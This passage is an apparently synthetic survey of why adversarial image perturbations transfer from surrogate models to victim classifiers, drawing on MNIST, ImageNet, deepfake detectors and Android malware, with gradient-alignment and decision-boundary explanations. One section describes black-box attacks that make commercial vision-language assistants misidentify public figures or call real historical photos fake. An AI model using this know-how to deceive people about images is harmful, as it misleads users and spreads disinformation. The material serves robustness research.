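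The smallest perturbations raised the error rate of the network trained on other digits to 5.9%, only about four percentage points above its rate on clean images. Making the perturbations about 60% larger raised the error rate to 43%, while noise of that larger size had almost no effect. The larger perturbation points in the same direction but moves the digit well past the first network's decision boundary, so the digit is more likely to cross a slightly different boundary too.

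Larger perturbations also help adversarial photographs transfer, even when smaller ones are enough to fool the surrogate. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the perturbation limit from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1%, because nearly all that could succeed already had. The number that transferred grew by more than 20%.

The digit experiment also gives an early hint about whether transfer depends more on the data or on the network. At the enlarged size, the examples caused 98% error on a network that shared the training images but not the design, and 43% on one that shared the design but not the images. In the opposite direction, examples from the network trained on the second half caused 27% error on the network with the same design and 50% on the one with a different design. Sharing a design therefore did not visibly increase transfer. But three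 networks are too few to settle the question, and both halves of the data came from the same collection of digits, with the same statistical patterns. Transfer between the halves shows that the weakness does not depend on particular training images, but it may still depend on patterns that both halves contain.

In another experiment, Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial examples with minimal perturbations for each of six digit classifiers and tested them on the other five. The linear classifier with the heaviest weight decay needed the largest perturbations, averaging 0.14, and its examples caused between 34.4% and 76.2% error on the other classifiers. Examples from a network with two hidden layers had perturbations averaging 0.058 and caused between 2% and 28.9% error. These rates need to be compared with each classifier's error on clean digits. The linear classifier with the heaviest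 weight decay got 21.1% of the network's examples wrong, but it also got 21.2% of the clean training digits wrong.

### From digits to photographs

For some years, high transfer rates measured on small datasets shaped expectations. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reported misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94% on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using a surrogate trained with only 800 queries to the victim. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that this line of work used small datasets and that the attacker controlled the victim's training and test sets.

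Rozsa, Günther and Boult found much less transfer on ImageNet in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016). They chose 10,000 images, ten per class, that eight well-known networks all classified correctly. For each network, they moved every image along an attack direction just far enough to change the label, then tested the results on the other seven. With gradient-sign perturbations, 29.00% of the examples from VGG-16 fooled VGG-19, its close relative. The rates were 14.23% and 12.88% between two versions of GoogLeNet, and 12.13% and 7.97% between two ResNets of different depth. Transfer rates for two other attacks, which weight each pixel by its gradient instead of moving all pixels equally, never exceeded 9.99%.

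Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the same year, using five ImageNet networks that overlapped with those eight. They started with 100 images that all five classified correctly. Between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples built against one network also fooled another, depending on the pair.

Perturbation size probably explains most of this disagreement. In Rozsa and colleagues' example image of a tiger shark, the largest change to any pixel is 1 on the 0–255 scale for VGG-16 and 9 for ResNet-152. Liu and colleagues let the root-mean-square change reach about 23. They also tried changes below 2, which fooled the network they were computed from but transferred poorly. Rozsa and colleagues saw the same relationship in their own results. Examples from the ResNets, which needed the strongest perturbations, generally transferred best, and examples from AlexNet almost never transferred.

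Results on digits misled people because the experiments allowed such large perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues changed MNIST pixels by 0.25, which is about 64 on the 0–255 scale. The usual cap for photographs is now 16 or 8. The perturbations of Liu and colleagues would also exceed these caps, since their root-mean-square change was 23 and some pixels must have changed by at least that much.

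### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

Liu and colleagues were the first to ask whether the attacker's target label also transfers to other networks. For each image, they picked a target label far in meaning from the true one. The network the attack was built against gave the target label every time. Other networks gave it for between 0% and 4% of the same adversarial images, and larger perturbations did not raise that rate.

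They then optimized each example to raise the average probability that four networks gave to the target class, and tested it on the fifth network. An example that has to work on several networks can rely less on the peculiarities of any one. The table shows how often the fifth network gave the target label.

| Victim | One surrogate | The four other networks together |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% |
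| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

The joint examples were larger, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 instead of 23. Size alone cannot explain the improvement, because enlarging the single-surrogate examples did not help. The choice of surrogates also seems to matter. Each ResNet victim had two other ResNets among its four surrogates, while VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, whose rates were lower, had no surrogates from their own families.

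Untargeted adversarial examples built against four networks transferred almost perfectly to a fifth, which classified at most 6% of them correctly. This happened even though the perturbations, at about 17, were smaller than those built against a single network.

Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai.com, a commercial classifier whose training data, design and label set they did not know. Of the targeted examples computed from VGG-16 alone, 57% got labels unrelated to the true content and 2% got labels close to the target. For examples computed from four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged closeness by eye. In one successful case, a picture of a viaduct altered to be classified as "window screen" got the labels "window" and "wall".

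An untargeted example succeeds if the victim model gives any wrong label, even if the cause is plain damage to the image. For a targeted example to succeed, the victim must give the specific wrong label that the attacker chose when building the example on the surrogate, which rarely happens by accident with 1,000 classes. When Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images, none of the five networks gave the target label. Targeted transfer is therefore better evidence that two models share a weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses it as a control for this reason and warns that more permissive tests can overestimate genuine transfer.

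Average transfer rates do not show which individual examples will transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated, for individual inputs, the probability that an adversarial example built from them would transfer. For targeted attacks, the mean probability was 0.02 and no input exceeded 0.6. For untargeted attacks, very few inputs reached 0.8. The paper concludes that it is difficult to predict whether a single example will transfer, which is a problem for an attacker who gets only one attempt.

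### The same two models under different attacks

Kurakin and colleagues noticed that the attacks that worked best on the surrogate transferred worst. They suggested that repeated steps overfit to the surrogate's parameters, much as a model can overfit to its training data. Researchers have since designed over a hundred attacks to transfer better. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared them under the same conditions and found that some did no better than older baselines.

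The tests use ResNet-50 as the standard surrogate, with 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, and the results vary widely. MI-FGSM takes many steps and follows a running total of past gradients, which steadies its direction. GRA is a later method from the same family. ViT is a vision transformer, an architecture very different from ResNet-50.

| Attack | Error on ResNet-50 itself | Error on VGG-16 | Error on ViT |
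|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| FGSM in many small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

With the models, images and budget held fixed, examples built against ResNet-50 with a plain repeated-step attack fool ViT 7.5% of the time, while a different attack raises the rate to 46.3%. The second attack is slightly worse at fooling ResNet-50 itself. A low rate from a plain repeated-step attack is therefore weak evidence that two models have little in common, because a better attack may find a shared weakness that the first one missed.

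Wang and colleagues count every adversarial example that the victim misclassifies, without filtering by how the surrogate classifies it. This probably explains why a network trained to resist attack had an error of about 40% under each of the first three attacks in their table, even though those attacks differ a good deal in strength elsewhere. Its error under GRA was 49.7%. The similar rates under the first three attacks look like the network's error on clean images.

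### Commercial systems that read images

Earlier attacks mostly targeted classifiers that output one label, but current commercial assistants accept an image with a question and answer in words. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested whether perturbations computed from public image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use) would change those answers. They had no access to the internals of the commercial systems, and they used only techniques that have been public for years, to establish a lower bound on what an attacker can do.

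One test used eight photographs of well-documented historical events, perturbed so that a model would judge the events to be fake. Each of six models was given every image five times. Claude Opus 4.6 called the event fake in 37.5% of trials, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 47.5%, GPT 5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick in 67.5% each, Grok 4.2 in 97.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in 100%.

A second test measured targeted and untargeted transfer on the same images. Zhang and colleagues took photographs of ten public figures and perturbed each one towards each of the other nine, producing 90 images. They then asked four models to identify the person in each image.

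| Model | Failed to name the right person | Named the intended wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

Targeted attacks still succeed less often than untargeted ones, but their success rates of 22% to 54% on undisclosed commercial models are far above the 0% to 4% that Liu and colleagues got from single surrogates in 2016. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and an attacker here chooses among ten faces instead of 1,000 classes. The untargeted figures also count cases where the model could not recognise the person in the original photograph as successes.

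The attacks were less effective on images with prominent text, apparently because the models read the text well. For pictures of medicine packaging, the researchers had to raise the perturbation budget from 8 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. When they perturbed only the photograph, not the text, in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. An attentive viewer could notice some of the perturbations even at the lower budgets, and a model's long answer sometimes revealed the attack by naming the false object.

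Zhang and colleagues distinguish this kind of attack, which makes a model misperceive an image, from image attacks that try to make a model break its rules. Earlier studies found that the rule-breaking attacks transfer unreliably. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by saying that misperception attacks act on low-level visual representations that different architectures share. The commercial developers have not disclosed their systems' training data or encoders, so these success rates cannot show whether the shared weakness comes from similar data, similar components or both.

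### Which surrogate, which victim

To separate those causes using models whose history is known, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) built 60 detectors of manipulated faces for *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They combined six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images (one for each of four types of manipulation and one mixing all four). They perturbed 2,000 manipulated images against each detector with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and counted a transfer when another detector that had detected the original fake classified the perturbed version as authentic. They tested each of two attacks on 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and victim.

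The first attack was AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks. The second was a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack designed to push the image past the decision boundary by a set margin and to work even when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled or noisy. On average, AutoAttack examples transferred 7.21% of the time and Carlini–Wagner examples 19.52%. The margin and the altered copies used in the second attack may each have contributed to the difference.

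Mamede and colleagues then compared pairs that shared one characteristic to pairs that did not, holding the other characteristics fixed. The table shows the increase in transfer rate in percentage points.

| Shared by surrogate and victim | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Type of manipulation in the training images | 3.19 | 19.03 |
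| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight increases are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but their order of size depends on the attack. With AutoAttack alone, transfer appears to depend mostly on design and only a little on the data, whereas with the other attack alone, both kinds of data appear to matter more than design. An experiment with a single attack therefore isn't enough to determine how much of transfer comes from models and how much from data.

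The large effect of pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as "the training data". Two detectors trained on entirely different fakes can still share a weakness because both started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The study has only one training run for each combination, so it cannot show how much these figures would vary between runs.

### Why a failed transfer attack does not show robustness

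A model can resist a transferred attack and still be vulnerable to one built against it, as the three-pixel classifiers introduced earlier show. The perturbation computed from classifier A raised classifier C's day score from 0.3 to 0.6, so the transfer attack failed. But the FGSM perturbation computed from C itself, (−0.05, −0.05, 0.05), uses the same budget and lowers the score from 0.3 to −0.2, which flips the label. The transfer attack failed because A's gradient did not point in a direction in which C was weak.

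When Mamede and colleagues attacked each deepfake detector directly, AutoAttack succeeded on 99.78% of images on average and the Carlini–Wagner attack on 99.96%. The same detectors withstood about 93% and 80% of the transferred examples, respectively. The low transfer rates came from poor matches between surrogates and victims, and a luckier or better-informed attacker might have chosen a better-matched surrogate.

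To test the effect of a wider choice of surrogates, the researchers counted an image as vulnerable if an example from any surrogate, under either attack, fooled the victim. The average rate rose to 96.37%. It was still 64.48% after they excluded every surrogate that shared the victim's exact design or whose training set contained all of the victim's manipulated images.

That last figure is an upper bound, because it assumes an attacker who knows which surrogate to use for each image, or who can try them all and see the victim's answers. Under the stricter rule, each image has 60 or 80 perturbed versions, depending on the victim, so an image near the detector's threshold has that many chances to cross it. The exclusions also allowed surrogates with the same pretraining as the victim, which was the most important shared characteristic for the more transferable attack. The 64.48% therefore does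 not describe attacks from unrelated models, but it does show that keeping a model's design and full training set secret gives limited protection against someone with many surrogates and a way to test them. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about commercial systems, where an attacker can try variants privately before using one in public.

A developer estimating the risk cannot test every surrogate that an attacker might train. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, therefore propose testing a sample chosen by similarity to the victim model. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks respond internally to the same inputs and gives a score between 0 and 1. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57. Cox and Bunzel suggest using at least three surrogates, including at least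 one that scores above about 0.55 against the victim and at least one below about 0.35, and then estimating the overall risk by regression. Attacks built on similar surrogates should exploit the weaknesses that transfer most easily, while attacks built on dissimilar ones may exploit others.

Cox and Bunzel propose this framework but do not test it. The detector results give a reason to expect difficulty, because a different kind of similarity predicted transfer under each attack. A single similarity score could rank the surrogates correctly for AutoAttack but wrongly for the Carlini–Wagner version, so a test plan would need to vary the attacks as well as the surrogates.

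## Explaining transfer by similar gradients

A perturbation computed from a surrogate fools a victim only if it also raises the victim's loss. One of the earliest explanations of why this often happens is that models trained for the same task end up with similar input gradients, so the same changes raise both models' losses.

### Resemblance to a shared linear classifier

Goodfellow and colleagues based this idea on their argument that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. If a model's loss is nearly linear around an image, any perturbation at less than 90° to the gradient raises the loss, and a large enough perturbation changes the label. Adversarial examples then fill broad regions instead of isolated pockets, and two models' regions can easily overlap. In support of this, they perturbed an image of a digit along its gradient signs and found that the wrong labels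 persisted over a wide, continuous range of perturbation sizes ε.

Two models often give the same wrong label, which overlap alone does not explain. To explain it, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. They argued that this classifier would have roughly the same weights if trained on a different subset of the data, because learning algorithms generalise. Two networks trained on different images would therefore resemble linear classifiers with similar weights, and a perturbation aligned with those weights would push both networks towards the same class.

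They tested the resemblance by computing FGSM examples from a maxout network and giving the ones it misclassified to two simpler models. One was a softmax classifier, which is linear up to its final conversion into probabilities. The other was a shallow RBF network, which is much less linear because each unit responds strongly only to inputs near a particular point.

| Second model | Gave the maxout network's wrong label | Gave it, counting only cases where both models erred |
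|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

The first column mostly reflects how often the second model erred. Dividing it by the second column gives that error rate, about 65% for the softmax classifier and 29% for the RBF network. The second column removes this difference in error rates, and the linear softmax classifier still agrees with the maxout network far more often than the RBF network does.

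The 54.3% is surprisingly high for the less linear model, since two models choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the RBF network has a strong linear component, because it also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time. But some digits are easy to confuse, so two classifiers that both misclassify a 4 may well both label it 9, whatever their gradients. The experiment has no control for this, such as the agreement rate on misclassified unperturbed images, so the gap between 84.6% and 54.3% is better evidence for shared linearity than the 84.6% alone.

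Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all of the maxout network's mistakes, or all of those that transfer. The hypothesis also gives no way to calculate how much should transfer between two particular models. Its premise is doubtful for deep networks, because Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient changes greatly between an image and its FGSM counterpart.

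### The victim's loss under a transferred perturbation

Demontis and colleagues needed a weaker assumption, that each model's loss is roughly linear around the image under attack. The two models do not have to resemble a common classifier. Write ℓ(x) for the victim's loss on image x, g for the victim's input gradient there, and ĝ for the surrogate's. The derivation for the ℓ2 norm has four steps:

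1. Measure transfer by the victim's loss on the perturbed image, ℓ(x + δ), where δ is the perturbation computed from the surrogate.
2. Replace that loss with its linear approximation, ℓ(x) + δ·g.
3. Find the perturbation of length at most ε that raises the surrogate's linearised loss the most. It points along the surrogate's gradient and uses the whole budget, so δ = ε·ĝ/‖ĝ‖.
4. Put this δ into step 2. The victim's loss then rises by

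Δℓ = ε·(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ ≤ ε‖g‖

The dot product ĝ·g equals ‖ĝ‖‖g‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients, so the increase equals ε‖g‖cos θ. It reaches its maximum, ε‖g‖, when the gradients point in the same direction, as they do when the surrogate and victim are the same model.

Suppose the victim's gradient is g = (3, 4), the surrogate's is ĝ = (4, 3), and ε = 0.1. Both gradients have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the transferred perturbation raises the victim's loss by 0.1 × 24/5 = 0.48. With full access to the victim, the attacker could raise it by 0.50. If the surrogate's gradient is (4, −3) instead, the dot product is zero and so is the increase. The increase is proportional to the length of the victim's gradient but doesn't depend on the length of the surrogate's, because only the surrogate's direction enters the formula.

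The three-pixel classifiers fit this pattern. The cosine between the gradients is 0.96 for A and B, where the perturbation transferred, and −0.30 for A and C, where it did not.

The cosine between the two gradients measures transfer under the ℓ2 norm. Under ℓ∞, which most transfer experiments use, the attack uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient ĝ, and the victim's loss increases by ε·sign(ĝ)·g. If g = (3, 4) and ĝ = (4, 3), the signs match, so the transferred attack does exactly as well as a direct one. If ĝ = (4, −3) and ε = 0.1, the attack lowers the victim's loss by 0.1. Under ℓ∞, surrogate gradients with the same cosine to g can transfer differently.

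### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues used three quantities to compare models, averaging each over many inputs:

- Size of the victim's input gradient, S = ‖g‖. Under ℓ∞ the relevant length is the sum of the absolute values.
- Gradient alignment, R = (ĝ·g)/(‖ĝ‖‖g‖), the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Under ℓ2 it is also the transferred increase in loss divided by the increase from a direct attack.
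- Variability of the surrogate's loss, V = E[ℓ̂(x)²] − E[ℓ̂(x)]², where ℓ̂ is the surrogate's loss and E averages over surrogates trained on different samples from the same source.

The first two follow from the derivation. The third matters because a real attack takes many steps and stops near a local peak of the surrogate's loss. If retraining on a fresh sample moves that peak, the victim probably has no peak in the same place.

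The alignment between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is attacked, but the size of the victim's gradient differs, so adversarial examples can transfer better in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this after training a maxout network partly on adversarial digits to make it more resistant. Examples computed from an ordinary network caused 19.6% error on the resistant one, while examples computed from the resistant network caused 40.9% error on the ordinary one.

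### Tests on digits and Android malware

Demontis and colleagues first tested these quantities on handwritten 8s and 9s. In each of ten repetitions, they trained the victims on 5,900 digits and the surrogates on another 5,900, then attacked 1,000 test digits with perturbations measured in the ℓ2 norm. They trained the surrogates on the digits' original labels, without querying the victims. They used six kinds of classifier, including linear models, neural networks and random forests, each in a more complex and a simpler version. The simpler version usually had a stronger penalty on its weights, which kept it from fitting its training data as closely.

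For each kind of classifier that a gradient attack could target directly, the simpler version had smaller input gradients and was harder to fool. This pattern did not hold across kinds, since the complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.

Simpler versions also made better surrogates on average, even when trained on only 20% of the surrogate digits. Their loss varied less between training samples, which fits the idea that an attack on them finds loss peaks that other models share. Simplicity therefore protects a victim model but makes a surrogate more useful to the attacker.

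The test of this difference gave a p-value below 0.01 for every kind of surrogate. The test counted the repetitions, out of ten, in which the simpler version transferred better, so a value that low means that all ten agreed. It shows a consistent direction but does not measure the size of the advantage.

Higher gradient alignment between the two models correlated with greater transfer, measured as the victim's error under the transferred attack divided by its error under a direct attack. It also correlated with more similar perturbations from the two models. Both correlations were statistically significant, but the second is less informative. The best ℓ2 perturbation of a linearised loss is the gradient rescaled, so similar gradients produce similar perturbations almost automatically.

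The second test used Android apps, which the classifiers labeled as malicious or legitimate based on which of 5,000 features, such as permissions, each app had. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but could not remove any, since that might stop the app from working. The main results held in this test too. With 30 added features, attacks built on the simpler surrogate transferred better in at least nine of the ten repetitions for every kind of classifier.

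The derivation does not cover random forests, which have no input gradient, yet attacks built on other models transferred well to them on digits. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that separated 8s from 9s by whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An ℓ2 attack changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross some such threshold on each path through a tree. The malware attack changed only a few features, and the forests were much more robust to it. Transfer can therefore result from the thresholds in the victim model, without any gradient alignment.

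### Curvature and smooth surrogates

The linear approximation gets worse as perturbations grow, because the increase it gives is proportional to ε while the error from curvature can grow with ε². If the curvature of the victim's loss in the earlier example is at most 10 in any direction, the approximation is off by at most 5ε². At ε = 0.1, the loss increases by 0.48 ± 0.05. At ε = 1, the change is 4.8 ± 5, so the loss might even fall.

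Goodfellow and colleagues' resistant network had a slightly higher error rate on examples computed on the ordinary network (19.6%) than under a direct FGSM attack (17.9%). According to the formula, if both losses were linear, a transferred perturbation could not do more damage than a direct one of the same size. The difference is small and is in error rates rather than losses, but it suggests that the resistant network's own gradient was not the best guide to its weaknesses.

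The surrogate's gradient can also fluctuate over very short distances. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes some failures of transfer to these fluctuations. In a test on 5,000 images, averaging the surrogate's gradient over several samples near the image raised its cosine similarity with the victim's gradient. The averaging seems to remove fluctuations peculiar to the surrogate and keep more of the gradient that the two models share.

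A smoother surrogate should then need less averaging. *TRS* (2021) derives upper and lower bounds on transfer from the similarity of the models' loss gradients and the smoothness of their losses. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses the lower bound to study how these two properties interact. It measures smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss around an image, averaged over many images. The bound depends on the worst image in the data, so it gives a reason to measure such averages but does not guarantee that they predict transfer.

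Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 in different ways and used them to attack other networks. The table shows results against VGG-16, with ε on the 0–255 scale. The first two penalties discourage large gradients with respect to the pixels, one for the loss and one for the logits. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for parameters where nearby values also give a low loss.

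| Surrogate's training | Gradient cosine with VGG-16 | Success at ε = 4 | Success at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% |
| Penalty on the logit gradients | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% |
| SAM and the logit penalty | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% |

The second row nearly isolates the effect of smoothness. Its surrogate has about the same alignment with the victim as the ordinary surrogate, but its success rate at ε = 8 is almost 22 percentage points higher.

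Across all the surrogates, alignment mattered most for small perturbations and smoothness mattered more as perturbations grew, as expected from the curvature argument. With a ResNet-50 victim, the correlation between alignment and transfer fell from 0.91 at ε = 4 to 0.76 at ε = 16, while the correlation between smoothness and transfer rose from 0.54 to 0.75. Together, the two properties accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer, depending on the dataset, victim and perturbation budget. However, each dataset had only one surrogate architecture, so these figures describe the effect of training methods, not architecture.

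Adversarial examples sometimes transferred better from a less smooth surrogate. On CIFAR-10, SAM did better than the loss-gradient penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons, although it produced less smooth networks. On ImageNette, a small set of ImageNet classes, the penalty did better in 11 of 12. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider their results partly in conflict with Demontis and colleagues' advice to use strongly regularised surrogates.

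### Why a little robustness helps

The same trade-off may explain a puzzle about adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples computed against it. Networks trained with a small budget make unusually good surrogates, but a larger budget removes the advantage. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, reproduced this pattern on ImageNet. They used versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training budget to attack Swin-B, a vision transformer, with an attack budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale.

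| Training budget (0–255 scale) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on Swin-B | 41.2% | 88.4% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 62.2% | 44.4% |

Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects. A small training budget makes the surrogate much smoother and reduces alignment only slightly. A larger budget adds little further smoothness, but alignment keeps falling. They attribute this continued fall to the growing difference between the adversarial training images and the ordinary images the victim learned from.

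Jiang and Chen's measurements complicate the second half of this explanation. They compared a network's gradient at an image with its gradients at slightly altered copies. The average cosine similarity was 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for several adversarially trained networks, but only 0.80 for the one trained with a budget of 8. Its gradient direction was less stable than those of the more mildly trained networks, so lost alignment may not be the only reason it transfers poorly. The two groups measured different things, however, and a loss with little curvature can still have an unstable gradient direction if the gradient is tiny.

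Stability also determines whether averaging helps. Many attacks randomly resize and shift the image at every step, which in effect averages the gradient. On ImageNet, this raised the success rate of attacks built on the ordinary ResNet-50 by 14.9 percentage points but lowered it by 9.9 points for attacks built on an adversarially trained one. Jiang and Chen suggest that the robust network's gradient has little noise to remove, so the resizing mostly distorts it.

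Vision transformers were among the weaker surrogates in earlier studies, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that the way they were trained was the reason. Adversarial examples built against a transformer trained with SAM fooled DenseNet-121 on 69.9% of images, compared with 37.6% for a standard transformer of the same design, and they transferred better to all six victim models. But the standard transformer had also been pretrained on a larger dataset and fine-tuned with heavily altered images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SAM.

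### Low cosines, high transfer

The ordinary surrogate in Zhang and colleagues' table fooled VGG-16 on 71.4% of images, even though a cosine of 0.141 means an angle of about 82°. That alignment is weak but much closer than chance, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of only about 0.018. Under the linear formula, a cosine of 0.141 gives a transferred perturbation the same effect as a direct one about a seventh as large, which can be enough because direct attacks need only small perturbations.

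Noise in each gradient also lowers the cosine. If an ordinary ResNet-50's gradient has a cosine of only 0.64 with its own gradient at a point a tiny distance away, its cosine with another network's gradient at a single point probably understates how similar the two networks' gradients are over the whole attack.

Attacks can also fail despite good alignment. *RobustBlack* (2024) compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that robust victims align better with robust surrogates than with ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. But attacks that included a robust surrogate fooled the strongest victim at most 12.5% of the time. This fits the formula, in which even a well-aligned perturbation has little effect on a victim with small gradients.

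*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* separates the two factors by dividing the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same victim. In its results, adversarial examples transfer between robust models of different architectures, but only weakly between a robust and an ordinary model of the same architecture, so similar training can evidently matter more than similar design. The paper also attacks image filters, such as JPEG compression, that developers place before a classifier to remove perturbations. Examples computed with one such defence succeed against the others 80.4% of the time on average, at a budget of 4. Some of these filters have no usable gradient, so a gradient cosine cannot describe these cases, as with random forests.

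Gradient alignment at the clean image poorly predicts the outcome for individual images. Jiang and Chen added random resizing to an attack and looked at which images changed outcome. In all eight pairs of models they tested, these outcome changes were unrelated to changes in alignment at the clean image. They were related to changes in alignment averaged over the attack's ten steps in all eight pairs, but the median correlation was 0.22, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation.

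*FlyHack* (2026) compares models based on the wiring of a fly's visual system with ordinary convolutional networks. In this small experiment, attacks transferred between convolutional networks of the same size that differed only in their random seed, even though their average cosine was slightly negative (−0.08). The transfer rate was 29% when each perturbation was scaled to its source model and 50% at a fixed size. The fly models had a higher average cosine (0.14), but their attacks transferred less often than those between the convolutional networks when scaled to the source model (15%) and more often at a fixed size (61%). The convolutional results come from only six ordered pairs of networks, so the rates are too uncertain to refute the gradient account, but the choice of perturbation size again reversed the comparison.

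An attacker who does not know the victim cannot measure a surrogate's alignment with it. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) therefore considers a distribution of possible victims. In one version of its analysis, the surrogates only need to match the victims' average pattern of vulnerability. This is a looser requirement than reproducing the distribution faithfully or resembling any particular victim.

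### Where the alignment comes from

The derivation takes both models' gradients as given, so it doesn't explain why they align. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed to the shared training data, and a later proposal is that models learn the same features from those data. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that training data affect alignment. They trained some networks with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Against an ordinary VGG-16, the cosine between gradients was 0.141 for the ordinary surrogate and 0.035 for the Mixup surrogate. Against a VGG-16 trained with Mixup, the Mixup surrogate aligned better, with a cosine of 0.160 compared with 0.038 for the ordinary one. They also tried three other ways of altering the images or labels, but for these, training the surrogate the same way as the victim raised the cosine by less than 0.01.

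## Explaining transfer by nearby decision boundaries, and cases where it fails

Similar gradients explain why one perturbation can raise two models' losses, but the victim misclassifies the image only if the perturbation also moves it across the victim's decision boundary. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues therefore counted the separate directions that lead from an image to a misclassification and compared how far two models' boundaries lie from the same image.

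### Counting adversarial directions

The gradient is the steepest way to raise the loss, but other directions may raise it enough. To avoid counting near-copies of one direction, Tramèr and colleagues looked for perturbations at right angles to one another. Suppose a misclassification requires the loss to rise by γ, and write g for the input gradient. If the loss is linear near the image, a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can raise it by at most ε‖g‖. Each perturbation in the set therefore has to achieve at least the fraction

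α = γ / (ε‖g‖)

of the largest possible increase, which means that its cosine with the gradient must be at least α.

By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If k directions each have a cosine of at least α, then kα² ≤ 1, so k cannot exceed 1/α². Rotating the set until g makes the same angle with every member reaches this limit. An image with d values also has at most d perpendicular directions, so the largest possible number is

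k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

where the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. If ε‖g‖ = 10 and γ = 2, then α = 0.2 and there are 25 directions, each about 78° from the gradient. Doubling the budget gives 100. (The paper prints α upside down, which would give no directions at all in this example. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, state the bound correctly.)

Tramèr and colleagues applied the method to pairs of MNIST networks with an ℓ2 budget of 5. They tried several values of γ and kept the one that gave the most misclassifications. The last two columns of the table show how often random mixtures of the directions, also of length 5, fooled each network.

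| Networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the victim | Mixtures that fool the surrogate | Mixtures that fool the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

More than half of the directions transferred between the fully connected networks, but only about a seventh between the convolutional ones. The second figure probably understates what the convolutional networks share. When a set contains as many directions as possible, each one barely raises the surrogate's loss enough, so it may fail on a victim whose boundary is slightly farther away. A single step along the gradient transferred between the convolutional networks 68% of the time.

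The result was similar for Android malware, where each perturbation changed a separate group of at most ten features out of 1,000. On average, 42 such perturbations fooled the surrogate and 22 of them transferred.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that larger adversarial regions are more likely to overlap. Size cannot fully explain the overlap, because two random 44-dimensional subspaces of the 784-dimensional space of digit images would normally share only the zero perturbation. Something must also make the two models' regions point in similar directions.

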